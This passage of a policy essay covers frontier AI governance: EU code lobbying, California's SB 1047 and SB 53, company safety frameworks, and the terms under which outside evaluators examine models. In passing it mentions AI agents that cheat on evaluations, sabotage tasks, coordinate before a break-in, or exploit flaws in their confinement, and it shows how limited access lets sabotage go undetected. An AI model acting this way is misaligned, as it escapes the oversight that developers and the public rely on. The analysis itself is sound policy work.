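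Developers could attend the working groups like everyone else, and the AI Office also invited them to separate workshops with the chairs. The first took place on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that fifteen American companies made up nearly half of the invitees. About 350 other organisations could not attend these workshops. In the main meetings, organisers had switched off the chat and muted these organisations' microphones, so they had to submit questions beforehand, vote for the ones they liked and react with emojis.

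The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) announced that the chairs would invite campaign groups and downstream industry to extra workshops. Van der Geest says the organisers told campaigners at their workshop that only minor changes were still possible. People who join standards committees late also find that they can change little.

A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, denied any "structural favouring" and said everyone had the same opportunity through the same channels, according to Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own description of the process, which lists the developers' workshops as an addition to their other meetings. The Commission explained there that the code was mainly addressed to developers. That is a better defence, since the chairs had to find out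 whether proposed tests were feasible and few others could tell them. But it doesn't explain why, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's sources, participants never received the workshop minutes they had been promised.

Google told the Commission in January 2025 that the other participants heavily outweighed model developers. It was right about the numbers, since all of industry made up only about 20% of the participants. CSIS shared the worry and warned that a code written "against" industry would lack legitimacy. But the participants didn't vote, so their numbers are a poor measure of influence. A developer with a team of policy staff and regular workshops with the chairs can have more influence than a hundred organisations that each send one overworked person to a video call where they can't speak.

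Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, alleged that late in the process leading American companies had private meetings with the Commission and exclusive access to the latest text. They argued that the Commission had come to treat companies' signatures as proof of the code's success, which let the companies demand changes in return for signing. Nemitz knew the Commission well, having recently retired as a director there, but he and Oueslati were both arguing for a strict code. The American government had also sent the Commission a letter opposing the code, so concessions made in those months might reflect pressure from Washington as much as from the companies.

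### The consultants and the Ombudsman

The AI Office hired the consultancies Wavestone and Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies, a think tank in Brussels, to help it run the process. Microsoft had chosen Wavestone to help introduce its AI assistant in French companies, and gave it a partner award in 2024. Intellera belonged to Accenture, which sells AI services together with several large developers. Apple, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were among the think tank's paying members.

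Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that the three had prepared meetings, collected questions, and reviewed or summarised written comments. Someone who condenses hundreds of submissions into a few pages can make an objection look marginal, and the people who raised it may never find out. The two campaign groups documented the commercial ties but did not show that anyone had slanted a summary. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom they consulted, said that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but may be a political problem.

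The groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Kroet reports in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that they argued the Commission should have rejected any contractor with a vested commercial interest, as its own tender rules suggested. An earlier Ombudsman had warned in 2020 about giving policy contracts to firms with a stake in the relevant market. The complaint concerned the award of the contract, and the Ombudsman can make recommendations but cannot cancel a contract or rewrite the code, so a finding in the groups' favour would not have changed the testing provisions.

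### How much the companies gained

The drafts show that industry got what it wanted on discrimination but only part of what it wanted on outside testing. On the day the final code appeared, the trade association CCIA Europe, whose members include Google and Meta, complained in *AI Act* (2025) that the safety measures were still "overly prescriptive and disproportionate", and gave external evaluations as its example. The complaint had some basis, because the final text was stricter about outside testing than the second draft. Trade associations also have reason to complain even when they have done well, since it helps them in the next negotiation.

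The companies may have lost some ground on testing because they were spending their effort elsewhere, so the outcome does not show that the chairs could resist the industry on every subject. Someone from a nonprofit who followed the talks told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies had pushed back against external evaluation, but that this was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". Copyright rules threatened companies' access to the data on which they train their models, while outside tests cost little compared with a training run.

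The chairs called their chapter the best framework of its kind in the world, though they were assessing their own work. The Ada Lovelace Institute was more critical of the third draft. It considered the safeguards much weaker than in the first draft and thought the code mostly consolidated what companies were already doing or had promised to do. Like the threat of lawsuits, such a code does more to bring careless developers up to the industry's usual standard than to raise that standard.

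### Signatures and enforcement

Anthropic and OpenAI signed the code, and by early August 2025 Google had promised to, according to Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025). Amazon, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral also signed. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and objected to the rest, especially on copyright. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code would "throttle" the development of frontier AI in Europe. Meta's chief lobbyist had threatened months earlier not to sign without significant changes, so the refusal is weak evidence about the final wording.

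CCIA Europe said that signing the code put companies at a disadvantage, while Nemitz and Oueslati said that refusing to sign did, because a company outside the code has to prove that its alternative works equally well. They added that an American court might treat a refusal to sign as a lack of reasonable care, though a court would also want to know what Meta had done instead.

Timing explains part of the disagreement. The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaching them until a year later. During that year, signatories had to write documents and find evaluators, while companies that did not sign faced little immediate risk. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, one supporter of the code expected enforcement to be gradual and significant effects to appear by mid-2026.

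Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk and, if necessary, restrict or withdraw the model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

These powers let the AI Office define adequate testing case by case, much as the FDA did for drugs. To do this, it needs people who can tell a weak evaluation from a strong one. The chairs recommended a safety unit of 100 people, within a team of 200 for the whole Act, and said the Commission would have to hire faster and pay more to compete with the UK AI Security Institute. They also worried about the number of models, because they had written the chapter for 5 to 15 companies but expected hundreds of models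 to exceed the 10^25 threshold within a few years. If the threshold stayed the same, officials could spend their time on models well behind the frontier and have less left for the few that matter most.

### The standards meant to replace the code

The chairs described their code as a bridge to a harmonised standard, a technical standard that a European body writes at the Commission's request. The standards organisations CEN and CENELEC jointly run JTC 21, the committee that writes these standards for AI. Its members are national standards bodies, and many of the experts they send work for companies. Organisations that represent consumers, workers and small businesses can take part but have no vote.

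In 2023 the Commission asked for standards on high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, by April 2025, but the standards committee missed that date. The Commission had made the request before legislators agreed on the final Act, so experts began work on requirements that were still changing. They also could not simply copy existing international standards, because many of those help an organisation manage risks to itself, whereas the Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Delegations from more than thirty countries then had to reach consensus on a subject with little settled practice.

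Once the Commission cites a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the law, which gives the company a safe harbour. A regulator who still thinks its product is dangerous has to overcome that presumption. The code offers less protection. According to its third draft, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

The 2023 request did not cover frontier models, so a standard for testing them would need a separate request. The final code already lets developers rely on international standards where these cover the same subjects. A harmonised standard would give developers greater legal security, and their employees could sit on the committee that wrote it. By contrast, the AI Office chose the code's chairs partly because they had no financial interest in the outcome.

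## How developers' own policies became the reference point for law

The European Union had independent experts write its code of practice and then invited developers to sign it. California instead lets each large developer write its own safety framework. The state's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires the developer to publish and follow the framework, and the state can fine a developer that breaks its commitments. When Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law in September 2025, such frameworks had existed for only two years.

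### From voluntary policies to the Seoul commitments

METR, the nonprofit that measured Sol's time horizon, introduced the idea of frontier AI safety policies in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. In *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), the UK government encouraged other developers to publish their own before the AI summit it hosted in November.

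In a framework of this kind, a company promises to take certain steps if a dangerous model arrives, so people who disagreed about how soon that would happen could still agree on what the steps should be.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a framework setting its own thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless it reduced them, and not to develop or release a model whose risks it could not keep below those thresholds. Governments had expected to agree on shared thresholds at the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, but TVC News reported that the summit "went the other way". Britain declined to sign the Paris declaration, saying that it lacked practical clarity on global governance. Legislators who wanted thresholds in 2025 therefore had little to draw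 on except the companies' own.

### What twelve frameworks have in common

By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety policies, and METR reviewed them for nine elements. All twelve describe safeguards for released models, some form of oversight and a process for revising the policy. Nine set capability thresholds, and eight say when the company would halt development. Only seven commit to eliciting a model's full capabilities in testing, so that they don't underestimate what it can do. METR checked only whether each element was present, not how good it was.

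The companies agree more on which dangers to test for than on how much danger should count. Most frameworks cover biological weapons and cyberattacks. Only Cohere's and NVIDIA's cover illegal discrimination, which also dropped off the European code's list of compulsory risks. The thresholds for biological weapons, as of late 2025, show how much the wording leaves open to interpretation.

| Developer | Whom the model would have to help | How much help counts |
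|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (its "High" level) | A novice with a basic technical background, creating a known threat | "Meaningful" help, compared with the tools of 2021 |
| Anthropic | People with basic technical backgrounds, making or obtaining a weapon and using it | Enough to help them "significantly" |
| Google DeepMind | People with low to medium resources | Enough to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with having no generative AI |
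| Microsoft (its "High" level) | Someone with medium skills and a known weapon, or an expert and a new one | A "meaningful uplift" |

OpenAI's novice is close to Microsoft's medium-skilled person, since both have some technical education. The baseline a model is compared against matters more than these labels. Meta's framework considers how far a model would "uniquely" enable an attack, so help that people can already get elsewhere may not count.

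Suppose 20% of novices could complete a laboratory task with the tools of 2021, 50% can with a rival's model already on sale, and 55% can with a company's new model. The new model adds 35 percentage points over the 2021 tools but only 5 over the rival's model, so the company may find no significant increase if it uses the rival's model as its baseline. The next company can then use 55% as its baseline, and the danger can keep growing without anyone crossing a threshold.

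### "Reasonable assurance" and "reasonable care"

SB 1047, California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, was more demanding than SB 53. Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to provide "reasonable assurance" that a model did not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as an attack with mass casualties, and to certify this to a new state agency under penalty of perjury. The Attorney General could have sued before anyone was hurt, which mattered to the bill's sponsors, including the Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm.

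Anthropic wrote to the legislature in July 2024, offering to support the bill if legislators changed it. It wanted the state to punish developers mainly after a catastrophe instead of enforcing precautions beforehand. Under its proposal, developers would write their own safety protocols, and courts would consider the quality of a protocol when deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care. Anthropic also wanted to remove the new agency. OpenAI opposed the bill and argued that Congress should regulate frontier AI because it affects national security. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator also opposed it, warning that it would hurt start-ups and open models.

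In August Wiener accepted much of what Anthropic had proposed. The amended bill replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", dropped the agency and the perjury penalty, and removed most of the Attorney General's power to seek fines before harm occurred. Under the new wording, a developer had to take the precautions that the risk justified, rather than be confident about the result. A developer that had run every worthwhile test could therefore release a model even if serious doubts about it remained.

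The amended bill also listed factors for courts to consider when judging a developer's care, including the quality of the developer's safety protocol, whether the developer had followed it, and whether it was better or worse than those for comparably powerful models. This comparison would have written industry custom into the statute, although courts already treat custom as evidence.

Anthropic's letter was followed by a matching amendment, which is good evidence that the company influenced the text but weaker evidence that the public lost by it. Judges have long experience with reasonable care, whereas they would have had to work out what "assurance" meant. But developers already owed reasonable care under negligence law, so the amendment removed much of what was new about the duty. Dario Amodei then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI and the investors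 still opposed it.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting that it covered models based on their size and cost, although smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, he called for an approach "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", which led to a working group of experts. His objection fits poorly with the law he signed a year later, which also covers only the largest models and applies its main duties only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Lobbying by companies may have influenced the veto, but it is hard to say how much, because several of California's members of Congress had also opposed the bill.

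### What SB 53 asks for

The working group's *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended principles based on "trust but verify". SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it approaches a list of topics, including the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, and then to follow that description. The law contains no general duty to make a model safe or to take reasonable care.

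The first topic on the list is how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The clause doesn't specify any standard or who decides when an industry has reached consensus. One likely source of best practices is the Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers. Its *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes "emerging industry practices" for testing whether a model has dangerous abilities, and its *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* describes the science of measuring AI safety as still relatively immature. A developer could satisfy the clause by explaining how it uses guidance that its own association wrote.

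Companies also borrow from the law. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for developers, drawn from the European code, SB 53 and the common elements of existing frameworks. METR says it does not believe the template is state of the art or reduces risks to acceptable levels. A new developer could fill it in and have a framework that resembles everyone else's without knowing whether its models were safe enough. If Edelman's findings about discrimination law carry over to AI, a court might still count that framework in the developer's favor.

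Earlier drafts of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General update its definitions by regulation. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that in the final version, the state's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature. The definitions determine which models and companies the law covers, so updating an outdated one would require new legislation, which would create another opportunity to lobby.

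New York's RAISE Act ended up close to California's law. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended law, which takes effect in January 2027, drops the prohibition and cuts the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Kodama and Chen note that it still requires more detailed frameworks and faster incident reports than California's law does. Illinois has followed with SB 315. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the New York and Illinois frameworks as inspired by California's SB 53.

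New York dropped the only provision that would have required a regulator or court to decide whether a model was too dangerous to release. California had already made the same choice when it replaced SB 1047's duty of care with a duty on developers to publish a safety policy and comply with it. In both states, the developer's own policy now largely defines adequate testing.

### How good are the frameworks?

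Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve published frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a paper for SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses, evaluates and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process. The researchers scored each company on every criterion, giving 780 scores in all, and included the supporting passages and their reasoning for each.

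Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best commitment any of the twelve companies had made on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

In a hypothetical example, two companies are scored on three equally weighted criteria. The first scores 60%, 0% and 20%, and the second scores 10%, 50% and 20%, so each averages about 27%. A company that copied the better commitment on each criterion would score 60%, 50% and 20%, an average of about 43%, without devising any new commitments.

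The median is a reasonable stand-in for industry custom, and the 54% for best practice. They are 36 points apart, so a court or regulator that accepted custom as adequate would, on almost every subject, accept much less than some developer has already promised. But even 54% is well below full marks, which represent what SaferAI thinks older high-risk industries would expect.

| Part of risk management | Median | Best commitment on every criterion |
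|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

Companies could gain most from copying each other on governance, where they can also borrow from other industries. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated risk executive was also zero. Copying would help least with analysing and evaluating risks, the part closest to testing. A developer with all of its rivals' best commitments would still score only 39% there. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the necessary practices may still be in development.

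All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them, and qualified major decisions, such as a pause, with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate". Looking up what a vague term in the law means therefore often leads to a company document that uses the same term without defining it.

The scores have limits, which Stelling and colleagues discuss. They measure written commitments, so a careless company with a long policy might outscore a careful one with a short policy. The scorers recorded whether a commitment existed, not whether it was a good one, and had to use judgement. SaferAI also took its criteria from a framework that one of the scorers, Siméon Campos, had helped write. Someone who doubts that nuclear power is the right model for AI would not accept 100% as the target.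 The gap between the median and the best commitments is harder to dismiss, because the same scorers applied the same criteria to both.

### Anthropic rewrites its pledge

A company can also lower a standard it wrote for itself. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the first version of Anthropic's policy as saying that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safeguards fell behind. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which drops that commitment. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead contains a roadmap for safety work, regular risk reports, rules for outside review of those reports, and recommendations for the whole industry.

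According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's main argument is that catastrophic risk depends on what all frontier developers do. If one stops and the rest continue, that company falls behind and the public may be no safer. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

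Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a second reason, quoted in Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. He said the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure. But a firm that must act on a bad result has less reason to look for one. Requiring a milder response could make the testing more honest, though it also makes the results less useful.

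Two critics, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, had predicted in 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. Gallagher cites their prediction in writing for the Midas Project, which tracks changes to companies' safety policies. People disagreed about how firm the old promise had been. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic employee, argues that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if rivals made no similar commitments. A commenter on LessWrong replied by citing an earlier description of such commitments, which promised delay "if needed" and made no exception if rivals carried on.

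The collective argument has some force, since a company that paused alone for a long time could lose its place at the frontier. It is less convincing for short pauses. Six months later, OpenAI held back its largest planned training run of one type while rivals continued, although it did so after a serious incident and not because of a promise made years before. Anthropic has continued to revise its policy, and the changelog of the July 2026 edition lists four further versions between April and July.

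SB 53 would not have prevented the change, because a developer can materially change its framework without anyone's approval, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Gallagher reports that, just before the law took effect, Anthropic had also published a separate and much thinner document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy it. That document defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them, while the more ambitious policy stayed voluntary. A company can be fined for breaking its commitments but not for making weak ones, so one would expect this behaviour.

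### Consistency and adequacy

xAI's framework of August 2025 contained an unusually clear rule. The company would not release a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, Gallagher reports, it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and explained that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. If a company did this today, California could argue that it had violated its own framework. But xAI could have avoided the problem by setting the limit at 75%, or by exempting coding models in advance. SB 53 gives the state no obvious ground for objecting to either.

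The main objection to making companies' own policies binding is that the law can make a developer follow its policy, but a developer can do so and still test too little. The penalty is also small. The maximum is $1 million per violation and the revenue threshold is $500 million, so a single fine can never exceed 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

It can be hard to establish even whether a developer has followed its own policy. In February 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High in cybersecurity. Outside critics read its framework as requiring extra safeguards against misaligned behaviour at that level. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards for models that could also work autonomously over long periods. It says it has no robust way to evaluate that ability. No independent body could settle the question before the release.

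*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that SB 53 has no systematic way of verifying compliance, so enforcement depends on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. It quotes Newsom's own remark that the bill "does a little, not enough". This criticism is slightly unfair, because the law also requires developers to report serious incidents and to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. But developers write those documents too, and the law gives officials no power to test a model themselves.

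Defenders of the approach answer that it was the best choice for legislators who knew little. Ziosi and colleagues warn that early rules may lock in bad policies, while waiting leaves people exposed. SB 53 lets the companies, which have much of the expertise, design the precautions, and requires them to disclose evidence that later laws can use. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, has argued that the technology changes too fast for officials to define the best standards. *Trust but Verify* discloses that several people behind it have since changed jobs. Ball, who advised on the report, is now at OpenAI, and one of its writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, is at Anthropic. Another writer now works for the California office that receives incident reports. These moves don't refute the defenders' argument, but they show how small the group of experts is.

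The scoring study is the best evidence for the defence. SaferAI could compare twelve companies only because they had published their frameworks, and the comparison makes it harder for a company to claim that a commitment is impractical when a rival has already made it. Publication also exposed xAI's 71.9%, since critics could not have checked a secret policy. It is less certain that exposure leads to better frameworks, because Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments over time without a clear justification.

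Publishing developers' policies has so far made developers easier to criticise but hasn't clearly led them to promise more, though California has required publication only since January 2026. A legislature could keep the benefits and fix part of the problem by adding a minimum standard, such as a rule that developers may not count refusals as proof that a model lacks an ability. Someone would still have to write that standard, and several governments offered to help in late 2026.

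### Governments try to write best practice

On 12 October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced a programme to establish best practice for developing frontier models. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that AI progress has outpaced several ways of managing risk, and that some risks now appear during development, before release. The institute hopes the results could later inform formal technical standards. It says it "is not seeking to mandate requirements" and wants to contribute to an industry-wide effort.

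The institute has tested frontier models for three years and does not sell any, so it is better placed than a trade association to write best practice. Its weakness is access to models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. In September the institute said nobody outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* also mentions reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review. By October the institute was testing the latest generation again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Because it can lose access, the institute has to think carefully before recommending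 anything developers would strongly oppose.

American agencies published a voluntary document of their own on 16 October. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes its ten practices for handling incidents while companies train or test AI agents. Several are directly relevant to the Hugging Face break-in. Under these, developers should restrict agents to a short list of approved network connections, build ways to stop them quickly, and expect them to find and exploit any flaw in their confinement. The document also recommends starting or resuming a run only when the company's leadership is satisfied after a risk assessment, so the developer makes the final decision. Like NIST's earlier framework, the guidance may still influence courts, and developers may cite it in the frameworks that SB 53 requires.

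The Paris call for AI safety and security, which governments and companies signed on 9 November, goes further, at least in its written commitments. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), the signatories promised to create a common framework for evaluating advanced models and managing their risks, and to publish non-sensitive results in standard formats in a public repository. Developers promised to let qualified independent experts evaluate their models and to build ways to shut the models down. Governments promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage.

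A common format could help readers compare system cards, which is hard when the cards count refusals differently. But the call is not binding, and in Global News's *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, University of Ottawa law professor Florian Martin-Bariteau said it would never work without regulators to follow it up. BetaKit reports that the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta have not signed. The companies that signed include Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI, all of which SaferAI had scored at 34% or lower. SaferAI also signed, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026).

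## Who chooses, pays and admits the outside evaluator

The White House accord commits six companies to an independent auditor or evaluator, and developers that signed the Paris call promised to admit qualified independent experts. But the accord gives no clear instructions for the reviews it requires, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, citing Reuters. "Independent" is almost as open to interpretation as "reasonable", because an evaluator can be independent of a developer in one respect and depend on it in another. METR says it takes no money from frontier developers, as Curi reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026), but it can't examine an unreleased model unless the developer gives it access.

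An evaluator's independence depends on who selects and pays the evaluator, what it may see, whom it may question, what it may publish, and whether the developer can drop it. A developer can use any of these to change the published result, even if the evaluator is honest.

### How terms shape an honest report

Honest evaluators use different methods, and a developer that knows those methods can often predict the results. METR's estimate for Sol ranged from about 11 hours to over 270, depending on how METR treated cheating. A developer that wanted a low estimate could hire an evaluator that always counts cheating as failure, without asking it to change its methods.

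Payment matters partly because it sets the scope of the job. A client that buys six weeks of work on one question gets an answer to that question, even if the evaluator thinks another is more important. An evaluator that hopes for a second contract may also interpret ambiguous results in the client's favor, perhaps without noticing.

An evaluator with limited access can give a clean report on a model that has a real problem. Suppose a model sabotages its task once in every 1,000 runs. An evaluator allowed to examine only 500 runs has about a 61% chance of seeing no sabotage, and can then truthfully report that it found none. With 5,000 runs, the chance of missing it falls below 1%. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) find that evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. They also point out that the European code calls for "appropriate" access without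 specifying what that means.

Evaluators need to talk to staff because staff know which records are worth reading. One OpenAI team had noticed message-board activity among the agents weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. An evaluator might have heard about it in casual conversation if free to talk to anyone, rather than only to people the company chose.

Developers also influence what evaluators publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* describes a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. The same information can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger, so a developer can have a sincere commercial reason to remove the passage readers most need. A developer can also change how a report reads without removing any findings. RBC-Ukraine says OpenAI altered the structure, tone and emphasis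 of the outside report on the Hugging Face attack, though the investigators said their main conclusions stayed the same. METR needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team for its post about Sol.

If developers can drop evaluators, they can change who remains in the field even if no evaluator softens a finding under pressure. For example, developers might start with 100 outside evaluation contracts, half with strict evaluators and half with lenient ones, and each year renew 90% of the lenient contracts and 60% of the strict ones. After three years, about 36 lenient contracts and 11 strict ones would remain, giving lenient evaluators more than three-quarters of the work.

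Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies so that the companies keep working with them, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. If METR takes no money from frontier developers, the pressure on it probably comes from its need for access, so changing who pays would not remove it.

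In financial auditing, where the client pays, the best-known failure is Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms of its time. It audited the energy company Enron and also sold it consulting. In 2000 Enron paid it about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. When Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at Andersen, objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen stopped him from advising on the account. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding large debts, and Andersen, whose staff had shredded Enron documents, soon collapsed too. Congress then banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit, gave the choice of auditor to independent board members, and created a public board to inspect auditors, but companies still pay for their own audits.

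### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In September 2026 Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations whose staff would become "embedded assessors". The four are METR, Transluce, Apollo Research (which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers) and Goodfire (which analyses models' internal computations). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff. Each organisation gets a different selection of these resources.

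Apollo will have six people working within OpenAI for four months. They will check four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish two reports. The terms appear in thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes the announcements at length. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions.

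The terms are stricter for anything Apollo learns from employees. If an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing, but probably not that the monitor had been off for a week.

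OpenAI also approves the staff Apollo may interview. Assessors approached by other employees must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security risks or the protection of intellectual property. Each ground is reasonable in some cases, but OpenAI decides when it applies.

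METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions. METR can choose its own priorities and experiments within that run. But it had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour that would also have covered internal incidents, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the agreed scope is narrower. The two organisations have only a preliminary agreement on a second assessment, which would examine OpenAI's monitoring.

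Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour, and it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The two plan about eight more weeks of work in early 2027, when Transluce would also learn how test results affect release decisions. Goodfire will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. This work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Its role looks more like consulting than auditing, and thezvi cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying the company for over $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly refused, which suggests it values its independence.

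These terms give much less access than an employee has. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Thezvi adds that none of them will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. This omission is serious because SB 53 gives California no systematic way to check those commitments itself.

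OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations currently have no standards. It expects to deepen these relationships and use what it learns to help establish best practice. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. OpenAI is right about the lack of standards, but Altman had already offered one when he compared the access to an employee's. METR had similarly written in October that outside researchers should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying the same questions.

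Even so, the programme improves on earlier arrangements. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* warns that METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude was not an audit, because METR lacked the necessary access, had no right to disclose its findings, and had no assurance that they would affect a release. Apollo's four months are also longer than the four business days SecureBio had with Astra or the six days investigators spent at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack.

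OpenAI is also helping to write the missing standards. In May it published *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), hoping to inform these standards, and it says it is sharing its rules for embedded assessors to advance discussion of norms. If other developers copy these rules, a court could accept lists of approved interviewees as industry custom.

### Anthropic's terms for METR

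Anthropic had announced its own arrangement a month earlier, on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access, and only METR has the highest. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI.

| | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who selected the evaluator | OpenAI | Anthropic |
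| What it may see | Selected models, relevant training data, test results and records of flagged behaviour | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams see, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture |
| Whom it may question | Staff approved by OpenAI, and others once OpenAI is involved | Staff, whom Anthropic encourages to share information as they would with colleagues |
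| What it may publish | Two reports, minus confidential information; staff statements need confirmation | Findings on risks, incidents and practices, minus narrowly defined categories |
| How it may respond to redactions | Explain how they affect its conclusions | Challenge them publicly without revealing the withheld information |

METR's terms are better on access, interviews and publication, but they apply only to METR. SecureBio, which is at Anthropic's lowest level for outside evaluators, reviews one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish. Readers therefore need to know an evaluator's level to understand what an outside evaluation of an Anthropic model involved.

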